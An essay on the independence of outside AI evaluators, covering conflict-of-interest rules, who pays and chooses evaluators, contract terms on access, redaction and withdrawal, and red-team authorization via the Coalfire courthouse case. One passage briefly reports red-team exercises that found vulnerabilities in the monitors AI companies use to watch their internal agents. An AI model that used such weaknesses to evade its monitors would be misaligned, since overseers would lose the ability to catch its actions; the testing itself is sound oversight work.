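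Apollo has a clear rule for staff with financial interests, although it doesn't explain how it decides that someone has one. METR relies more on judgment. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes a test from METR's conflict policy. Staff should write down every potential conflict on an assessment and how the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider reading this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test can catch ties that nobody anticipated, but METR's own staff apply it and may be poor at imagining how an outsider would react.

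METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' rules, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. METR's disclosure doesn't specify which staff have these ties, so readers can't tell whether METR as a whole should withdraw or only a few people should step aside. METR could answer much of the criticism by stating, for each assessment, whether anyone who worked on it has such a tie.

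### AEF-1's independence conditions

A common standard would spare each evaluator from inventing its own tests. AEF-1 is the nearest thing the field has. Transluce's *Governance* page notes that Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, founded and chairs the forum that issued it. METR and SecureBio are among the early adopters. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results, and its independence provisions include the following:

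- **Control (section 2.2).** The system provider, meaning the developer under evaluation, must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- **Equity (section 2.4, item 3).** The disclosures must include any equity stake in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer holds.
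- **Employment (section 2.4, item 5).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Only the condition on control prohibits anything, and it is easy to meet because a developer can have a lot of influence over an evaluator without controlling it. A client that supplies 60% of an evaluator's income, for example, may have no vote on its board and no say in its management. The other three provisions require disclosure, so an evaluator with serious conflicts can satisfy them by reporting those conflicts.

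That is a defensible choice for a minimum standard in a small field, where a strict ban might leave nobody qualified to do the work. But a completed checklist does not show that the evaluator is independent. The forum's September letter goes further for embedded evaluators, saying that frontier companies should not own or govern them and that the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.

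### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies collective behaviour, doubts that such standards address the main problem. The November post describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at the funder Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the forum. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell had evaluators with comparable ties.

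The comparison raises a fair question about public trust. It is weaker evidence of which way the evaluators lean, because many people in this network worry about catastrophic AI risk more than most people do, and might exaggerate danger as easily as downplay it. The overlap between METR and Transluce also makes them more likely to share blind spots.

Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some of the billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees had sold their shares. People involved in the forum responded to the post by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) then reviewed AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and found it full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores existing research on conflicts of interest, noting that nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI and about a third are self-citations.

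The employment question is the easiest to criticize because it asks only about simultaneous work. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

According to Bak-Coleman, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to the report's transparency disclosures, which suggests that METR made the talks public itself. If so, the checklist was flawed, but METR did not try to conceal the talks. Even so, disclosure may not be enough. American accountants' ethics rules require a member of an audit team who discusses a job with the client to tell the firm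 and step off the audit. AI evaluation organizations could easily adopt the same rule.

Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited with evaluations and infrastructure in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR's website lists Cunningham as technical staff. Bak-Coleman cites notes that Cunningham published in September 2025, about five months before METR's assessment began, so even a one-year disclosure rule would probably have covered the move. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was drifting towards advocacy. A reader might therefore suspect harshness as much as leniency, and would need to know about the OpenAI job in either case.

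The remaining example is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and appears as a contributor on GPT-4o's system card. He later co-authored a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. If Bak-Coleman's account is right, this goes beyond a past payment, because Hewitt worked on both the developer's own assessment of the model and an outside evaluation of it. How serious this is depends on how closely the two pieces of work overlapped.

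Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 forbids control by the developer but not by its competitors. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Bak-Coleman's AI example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. But an investment is not control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would already require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The larger risk is probably that a rival could learn confidential information, or that two developers with stakes in each other's evaluators would both prefer lenient reports.

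Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the AI company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job, and he worries that he would lose both the job and future evaluations if his report were critical. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

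An obvious reply is that section 2.4 already requires the disclosure of potential conflicts in general, and an honest evaluator would mention all of these. METR's apparent disclosure of the job talks supports that reply. But people are bad at spotting their own conflicts, which is the reason to have a checklist at all. More specific questions would cost almost nothing:

| Tie | Gap that Bak-Coleman identifies | A question that would close it |
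| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | The checklist asks only about simultaneous work | Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor in the past 48 months, or discussed a job with either since the engagement was proposed? |
| Competitors | A competitor's stake requires disclosure, but nothing expressly bars its control | Does any frontier developer have equity, a board seat or special rights to information in the evaluator? |
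| Family | No prompt catches shares given to a sister | Does a close relative or partner of anyone on the team work for the developer or own part of it? |
| Donors | Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Which donors supplied more than 5% of last year's budget, and do they have stakes in a frontier developer? |
| Future access | No prompt covers the fear of losing later work | What further work with this developer is the evaluator seeking or discussing? |

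The last question can reveal an evaluator's hope of future access, but removing that hope would require changing who chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Bond ratings and pollution audits

Two studies from other fields measured what happens when that changes. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) looks at rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. These agencies once earned their money from investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. The study uses the years in between, when both agencies rated the same bonds but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

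The study compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued in the 1970s, before and after S&P's switch. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Comparing ratings of the same bond helps rule out the possibility that the bonds had become safer.

The comparison can't show which agency was more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. However, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. S&P's financial incentive explains this pattern much better than a general correction of earlier strictness would.

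Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, went further and ran a randomised trial. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed about half under a new system with four changes:

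1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' results.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

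Neither result transfers directly to AI. A second engineer can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. A second evaluator could still rerun the first one's tests on the same version of the model, or independently score a sample of the model's transcripts. Re-checking a judgment about a company's overall risk would be much harder. The bond study is the closer comparison for that kind of judgment, and its result is the less reassuring of the two.

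The Gujarat trial also tested its changes as a package, so it can't show that central payment would have worked alone, with plants still choosing their auditors and nobody checking the readings. METR's refusal of company money is roughly that untested arrangement, since developers still decide whether to give METR access. The law also required Gujarat's plants to accept an audit, whereas a frontier developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can, for now, usually refuse.

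### Changing who pays, chooses and checks

Pooled funding is the most popular proposal and probably the easiest to adopt. Under Tech Policy Press' plan, frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and supply the first money. A pool would make it harder for one unhappy developer to cut an evaluator's income. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and its members might all prefer undemanding evaluators. Developers who contribute voluntarily can also leave the fund.

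Industry-funded inspection can work. German boiler owners set up inspection associations in the 1860s after a series of explosions, and these grew into today's TÜV testing companies. But an exploding boiler usually destroyed its owner's factory, so owners had good reason to want strict inspectors. The harm from an AI model may fall mostly on people other than its developer, so a compulsory levy with independent trustees would be a safer way to fund evaluators. There is a precedent in American accounting, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee auditors and funded it through mandatory fees on listed companies.

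Assigning evaluators would deal with the selection problem that pooling leaves in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. Companies do select most private evaluators, but "entirely" is too strong because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund private evaluators.

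Random assignment is harder with a handful of qualified evaluators than with Gujarat's many auditors. If six organisations can do a job and conflicts rule out three, a developer can guess fairly well which one will be assigned. Specialisation narrows the choice further. As a partial solution, an outside body could draw up a shortlist from which the developer's independent board committee would choose. American law already makes the board's audit committee, rather than managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. The White House accord provides for a similar committee, so developers could do this without waiting for legislation.

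Accreditation would help buyers tell a competent evaluator from an incompetent one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on the qualifications and independence that accreditation might require. Accreditation alone wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen had licensed accountants when it approved Enron's books. Accreditation is more useful if the accrediting body re-checks finished work and can withdraw its approval. The American audit oversight board inspects a sample of audits, and in 2023 its staff found that in 46% of those they reviewed, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. AI evaluators have no comparable inspector, so nobody knows how often their work has similar deficiencies.

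An accrediting body would also need some independence from the organisations it accredits. Transluce, itself an evaluator, chairs the forum that wrote AEF-1. Such an arrangement is normal when a young profession drafts its first standards, but it would be a poor way to decide who loses accreditation.

Evaluators and developers could adopt limits on consulting sooner than any other remedy. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited strictly. Sarbanes-Oxley barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal audit and the design of financial information systems. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer had worked on that company's audit for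 the firm within the past year.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows why such limits matter. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, regardless of what it earns from the evaluation. Internal barriers between its consultants and evaluators might reduce the risk, but the partnership looks hard to reconcile with the forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier companies. Under a rule like the one for accountants, Accenture would have to choose between helping to sell Claude and evaluating it.

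## Contract terms on access, redaction and withdrawal

Even an independent evaluator needs the developer's models, data and cooperation, and it usually has to sign a contract to get them. Two rules would cover most of what that contract needs. First, the evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions without the developer's consent, and to say what the developer removed and whether it mattered. Second, once the evaluator has begun to see results, neither side should be able to withdraw without the public being told.

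Several organisations have published relevant terms or principles, but these bind a developer only once a contract includes them. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter covers editorial control, redaction, access, contact with the board and protection from retaliation. METR's 14 October statement of its approach to risk assessment includes a right to disclose that a developer has redacted something and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. Apollo's principles raise the question of whether the findings will influence the developer's decisions. A contract could address this by naming the decision and the executive who must respond. OpenAI's advice to specify the claim under test belongs in the clause on scope.

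### Access and time

The forum wants evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments inside the company. This is a sensible default, since the company has already accepted that somebody needs that access. But if the company's risk team can't see the training data, an evaluator with equal access can't see it either. The contract should also list the systems, records and model versions the evaluator needs, whether or not the company's staff can access them.

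Anthropic has gone some way towards the forum's standard. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six people, who get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, with around fifteen interviews. METR also lists two smaller exercises from this year, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI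 agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks can be enough to find vulnerabilities in a monitor, but it would be very little time to work out why a company's rate of progress had changed. The time allowed should depend on the question, and the evaluator should write both into the contract.

Developers will refuse some requests even under generous terms. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. A contract should let the evaluator publish a list of what it requested and didn't get. The evaluator should also disclose important things it never requested, because many readers would assume that eleven weeks inside an AI company included using its models.

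Deep access also limits what an evaluator's staff can say elsewhere. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid blanket statements such as that no developer is close to a certain capability. It treats confirming that METR lacks access to something as a possible leak, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean that some of the people who know most about unreleased models can say less in public than a well-read outsider. The forum asks developers to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. One useful limit would be to end the restriction on a fact once the developer has published it or released the model.

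### Who controls the text

Editorial control means the evaluator decides what its report concludes and how it is worded. If a developer must approve the text before publication, it has a veto, even if nobody calls it that. Before METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as robust formal oversight.

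I see no reason to doubt that account.

But OpenAI would have had the same power of approval if the results had been much worse, and a contract has to work in that case too.

The forum would allow developers only a time-limited redaction process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is the hardest of these to limit, because nearly everything a frontier developer knows about training models is commercially valuable. The word "critical" should narrow it, but the letter doesn't define the word or specify who decides what qualifies.

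A contract can fill that gap with a procedure. The developer might get ten business days to mark passages, give the ground for each, and offer replacement wording that keeps the point. For example, an exact growth figure for training compute could become a statement that compute grew too slowly to explain the company's faster progress. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes the text as it stands. If they disagree about a passage, the evaluator publishes the report on time without it, and a referee both sides chose beforehand decides whether to restore it.

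Ten days should be feasible, since METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November. Delay can also make a finding much less useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July, when the warning was no longer much use to outsiders. Most of that delay had nothing to do with redaction, since Anthropic's own report only came out in August.

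### Anthropic's October terms and METR's November reports

The terms that Anthropic and METR agreed for the embedded team seem strong as written. Anthropic has no veto over publication and can redact only within predefined categories, and METR is free to characterise the redactions. Three weeks after the announcement, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative for its conclusions about AI research acceleration. This does not necessarily mean that the new terms failed at the first attempt.

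However, both of METR's November reports describe a broader right, under which Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". That covers practically everything METR was there to examine. METR had started the work two months before the October announcement, so the two sides may well have agreed on its terms earlier. The November redactions are therefore poor evidence of how the narrower terms will work.

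Narrower terms might not have changed much, though. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a predefined category for trade secrets would probably cover nearly all of that information. Categories limit what a developer can redact only if they are narrow or if someone else decides what falls into them.

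Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defending the redactions. McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details had commercial value and that rival labs could use them to speed up their own work. The second reason has some force, because if the worry is that AI development is speeding up, it would be unwise to publish instructions for speeding it up further. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Either motive would produce the same redactions, so a reader can't tell how much each one mattered.

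Anthropic may also have shown METR more because it had broader rights to redact the report. A company will show an outsider its internal training metrics more readily if it knows they won't be published. An evaluator can reasonably accept this arrangement if the company can't redact its conclusions, as seems to have been the case for METR. But readers then have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself says.

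METR's terms have improved a good deal since 2023, although not in a straight line:

| Work | Developer's power over the text | What METR could tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic | Everything was under NDA | METR had no right to report its findings outside the companies |
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report | Sato later listed the redactions and said they hadn't affected the conclusions |
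| Research acceleration reports, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Embedded team, terms announced October 2026 | Anthropic can redact within predefined categories but has no veto | METR can characterise the redactions |

### When a redacted report still informs

A redacted report can still be useful if the remaining evidence is enough to support the conclusion. METR's main estimate partly meets this standard. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and some of the evidence for this is public. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, METR found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95%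 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Readers can also see how uncertain that figure is. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Someone who distrusts METR can therefore decide from the public part that "twice as fast" is a plausible reading of noisy data.

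The same reader is much less able to assess METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate was a subjective judgment about competing explanations, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh them. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might reasonably disagree with METR's estimate. The redactions would matter less if the evidence were clear, because most competent people would then read it the same way.

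*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publishing evidence along with verdicts. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Outside scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but Cotra thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets people evaluate the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Researchers at competing companies also mostly learn about each other's safety practices from public documents, because they find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private.

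Cotra wants competitors to learn from these reports, but Anthropic redacts them to stop competitors from learning how to go faster. A description of how a company monitors its agents can serve both aims, because competitors could copy the monitoring without gaining speed. The aims are much harder to reconcile in a report about what makes research faster. A contract could therefore give the developer a weaker right to redact safety practices than to redact training methods.

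A redacted report is misleading when the missing evidence supports a different conclusion from the rest. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally informative pieces of evidence, six suggesting danger and four suggesting safety, and the developer can remove any five. If it removes five that suggest danger, the reader sees four signs of safety and one of danger, even though nothing in the report is false. A note that "five items were redacted" doesn't help much, because the reader might assume they were a fair sample. The evaluator needs to be able to add that the missing items suggested danger.

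According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5. METR could correct that impression only because it had read the private version and could describe the difference.

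METR's review of 20 October covers the same risk report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Evidence on this subject can be harder to publish, because an example of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. An evaluator that has to withhold such examples could still say how many there are or give a severity score, so that readers learn how serious the problem is as well as whether the withheld evidence is favorable or unfavorable.

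A right to comment on redactions also doesn't cover evidence that a developer never included in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions, but it didn't assess whether leaving this evidence out of the public report was appropriate. In its March review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged the redactions against four criteria, starting with their scope. An evaluator should ask for the right to judge both redactions and omissions, because a developer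 that expects criticism of its redactions can leave the evidence out of the report instead.

### The board and retaliation

A developer can share secrets with its directors that it can't publish. The forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" between evaluators and company boards. In a contract, this could mean that the evaluator writes directly to a named independent director, without managers editing the message first, and that the board receives the unredacted report with a list of disputed redactions. Directors could then see whether managers were removing trade secrets or embarrassing findings. The board committee in the White House accord could take on this role.

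Contact with the board can't replace the right to publish, because directors may have the same interest in secrecy as managers. It is more useful for problems the company can fix itself, such as weak monitoring, than for questions where the company's interests differ from the public's.

The forum also wants protection for evaluators that choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions, citing risks such as retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. A lawsuit can silence a small nonprofit even if the nonprofit would win, so the developer should promise not to sue over conclusions, and to sue over confidentiality only if the evaluator publishes something that the developer properly marked for redaction. The promise should also cover individual staff, since threatening one researcher may work better than threatening the organisation.

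Funding is less of a problem for METR than for most evaluators. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and takes no payment from developers. But a developer can still end METR's access. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke, at its own discretion, any authority METR has over it. This is a good objection to calling embedded evaluators a substitute for regulators. A contract can make revocation slower and more visible, for instance with a two-year term and early termination only for listed reasons, but it can't force a developer to renew.

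The listed reasons for withdrawing access need careful wording, because a developer with a grievance will look for one that fits. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer might sincerely want to cut off an evaluator after such an incident, or might use the incident as an excuse after a bad report. The contract could let the developer suspend access immediately while an outside security firm investigates, and require the developer to restore access if the firm finds the problem fixed. The evaluator should keep its right to publish throughout.

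### Silent exit

The pilot behind METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report had a weaker exit term, which let a participating company leave without the public learning that it had taken part. Joining was voluntary, and a company's lawyers would be much more comfortable with an untested assessment if the company could leave quietly. Without that term, METR might have had fewer companies, or only those that expected to do well.

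Silent exit nevertheless misleads some readers. Suppose ten companies take part, three have bad results, and those three leave. The public sees seven clean reports out of seven, although the true figure is seven out of ten. If the seven reports are accurate, they don't mislead a reader who cares about only one of those companies. But anyone who uses them to assess the whole industry, such as a legislator deciding whether it needs regulation, will judge it far too favorably.

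The option to withdraw also affects companies that never took part. Suppose another ten companies stayed out, and 30% of them would also have had bad results. Of the thirteen companies now without a report, six are bad on average: the three that left and three of the ten that stayed out. An informed reader should therefore estimate a 46% chance that any company without a report is bad. That estimate is much too low for the three that left and too high for the ten that never joined, whose actual rate is 30%.

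Erick Turner and colleagues measured a similar effect in medicine in 2008, when they compared the published trials of twelve antidepressants with the full set registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. About 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of the full set by the regulator's analysis. Most of the gap came from unpublished trials, but some came from journals and authors presenting weak results favourably.

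A company's option to withdraw can influence a report even if the company never uses it. Until publication, the company can threaten to leave unless the evaluator softens a sentence, which gives it something close to a veto over the findings about itself. METR says its relationships with the companies already influenced the pilot, and the freedom to withdraw would add to that influence even if no one mentioned it.

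One remedy is to publish how many companies withdrew without naming them. An evaluator who reports that ten companies started and seven finished can correct the overall picture and still keep a promise of silence. This works in a large field, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If six could have taken part and five appear in the report, readers will work out which one is missing and may guess wrongly about why.

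A better remedy is to let companies leave silently only during negotiations and perhaps the first week, before the evaluator has produced any results. After that, the evaluator would publish the name of any company that left. Companies would still have time to discover that the terms were impossible or the evaluator careless with data, but they couldn't wait for the results before deciding whether to stay. METR would probably lose some participants under this rule. Allowing silent exit at any point may be acceptable in a first pilot, whose main purpose is to find out whether such assessments work, provided the evaluator explains the option prominently and doesn't draw conclusions about the industry. It would be much harder to defend in a regular report that people use to compare companies.

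### Announcing a withdrawal

Announcing withdrawals can be unfair to companies that leave for innocent reasons. In the example with ten participants, suppose one of the seven good companies leaves because of a merger. The public now sees four withdrawals, three of which hide bad results. A reader who knows these rates should think each of the four companies has a 75% chance of being bad, including the one that merged. The notice therefore has to include more than the fact that the company withdrew.

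American securities law has dealt with this for decades. When a listed company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must file a public notice within four business days. It must disclose which of the two happened and whether it and the auditor had disagreed, during roughly the past two years, about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. If the company falsely denies a disagreement, the former auditor can therefore contradict it publicly.

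In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer. Six days later the company disclosed in a filing that the firm was unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. The share price fell by about a third that day. A special committee of the board later found no evidence of misconduct by management, and a new auditor signed off the accounts in February 2025. The disclosure quickly alerted investors that something was wrong, though some may have overreacted. If the auditor had left without a public explanation, they would have known nothing until the company missed its next deadline.

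The American rule doesn't oblige the company to explain why the auditor left, and many notices just report the change and state that there were no disagreements. An AI evaluator's contract could easily close this gap by requiring each side to publish its own reason for the departure within four business days, along with any dispute over scope, access, redactions or findings. The developer could redact secrets from the evaluator's statement on the usual grounds, but not the fact of a dispute or its general subject.

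Super Micro had to find another auditor because listed companies must file audited accounts, but a frontier AI developer that loses its evaluator can carry on without one, at least until a law or a customer requires otherwise. The evaluator should therefore keep the right to publish whatever it established before the engagement ended, with the same redaction process and deadline as for a finished report. It should also keep enough records to defend its account, even if it has to return the developer's confidential files. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a draft can end the engagement the day before publication, attribute the split to a disagreement about methods, and leave the evaluator unable to publish or support its findings.

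## Writing an authorization for red-teaming

A red team needs explicit permission to attack, in addition to the access that good contract terms give an evaluator. Its members do things that would otherwise be crimes or breaches of contract, such as breaking into a server or getting a chatbot to write malware. A client can authorize only what it controls, so anyone else who controls part of the target has to agree too. The testers should also be able to prove on the spot that they have permission, even to someone who has never heard of the test.

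### NIST's rules of engagement

Computer security already has a standard form for this kind of authorization, the rules of engagement, which set out the agreed limits of a security test. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) explains how to write them and supplies a template. Much of the guide, which the US standards agency NIST published as SP 800-115, concerns penetration tests, which are authorized break-ins, usually to computer systems and sometimes to buildings.

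Senior managers of the organisation being tested and the leader of the test team sign the rules. Outside testers are responsible for making sure the right people have approved the work. An engineer who writes "go ahead" in a chat message probably can't bind the company.

The template calls for a list of systems the testers may attack and an "exclude list" of those they may not. If a system is on neither list, people may later disagree about whether the testers were allowed to attack it. The plan should describe methods in similar detail. If the testers may crack passwords, for example, it should state how they will obtain the passwords. It should also describe forbidden activities in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation".

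Fixed dates and hours limit the disruption, and a list of the addresses the test will come from lets administrators distinguish it from a real attack. The rules also cover how the testers store, send and delete what they collect, since a list of a company's weaknesses would be valuable to criminals.

Scarfone and colleagues regard the part of the authorization that covers incidents as critical. Testers may crash a system or find that a real intruder has already broken in. They need to know in advance whether to stop, whom to call and who can let them start again. Testers who enter buildings should also carry a signed form with contact details to show the police.

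The template has one serious gap. According to the guide's main text, anyone else who owns part of the network usually has to consent in writing too. But the template's signature page covers only the client and the testers, so someone who just fills it in could miss a signature the test needs.

### The Coalfire case

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. Coalfire sent Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the client authorized physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (Goodin, 2026) reports that the rules of engagement explicitly allowed lockpicking as long as it did no significant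 damage.

The work went well at first. A state trooper who came across the pair in the Judicial Branch's own building checked their authorization and let them carry on. In the morning, their contact found their business card on his desk and emailed his congratulations.

In September, DeMercurio and Wynn went to the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. Late at night they found a door unlocked, closed it, and then got past it anyway to document the weakness. An alarm went off, and they waited for the response. Six officers from two agencies arrived, checked their papers and told them they were free to go. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer, Diaz (2026), describes this part of the night as "surprisingly jovial". Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, though by Diaz's account nobody had asked him to come, and decided in less than a minute that the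 two men were going to jail.

De Mercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours there before their release on $100,000 bail. They were charged with burglary and possession of burglary tools, and faced up to seven years in prison. They say that the sheriff didn't tell the magistrate that the state had hired them, and that the magistrate later attested she would probably have released them if she had known.

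Their client, the Judicial Branch, did little to help. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes a Judicial Branch press release saying that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. In October its chief justice, Mark Cady, apologised to state senators for mistakes. Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security* reports that the county reduced the charges to trespassing that month and later dropped them, before a trial expected in April 2020.

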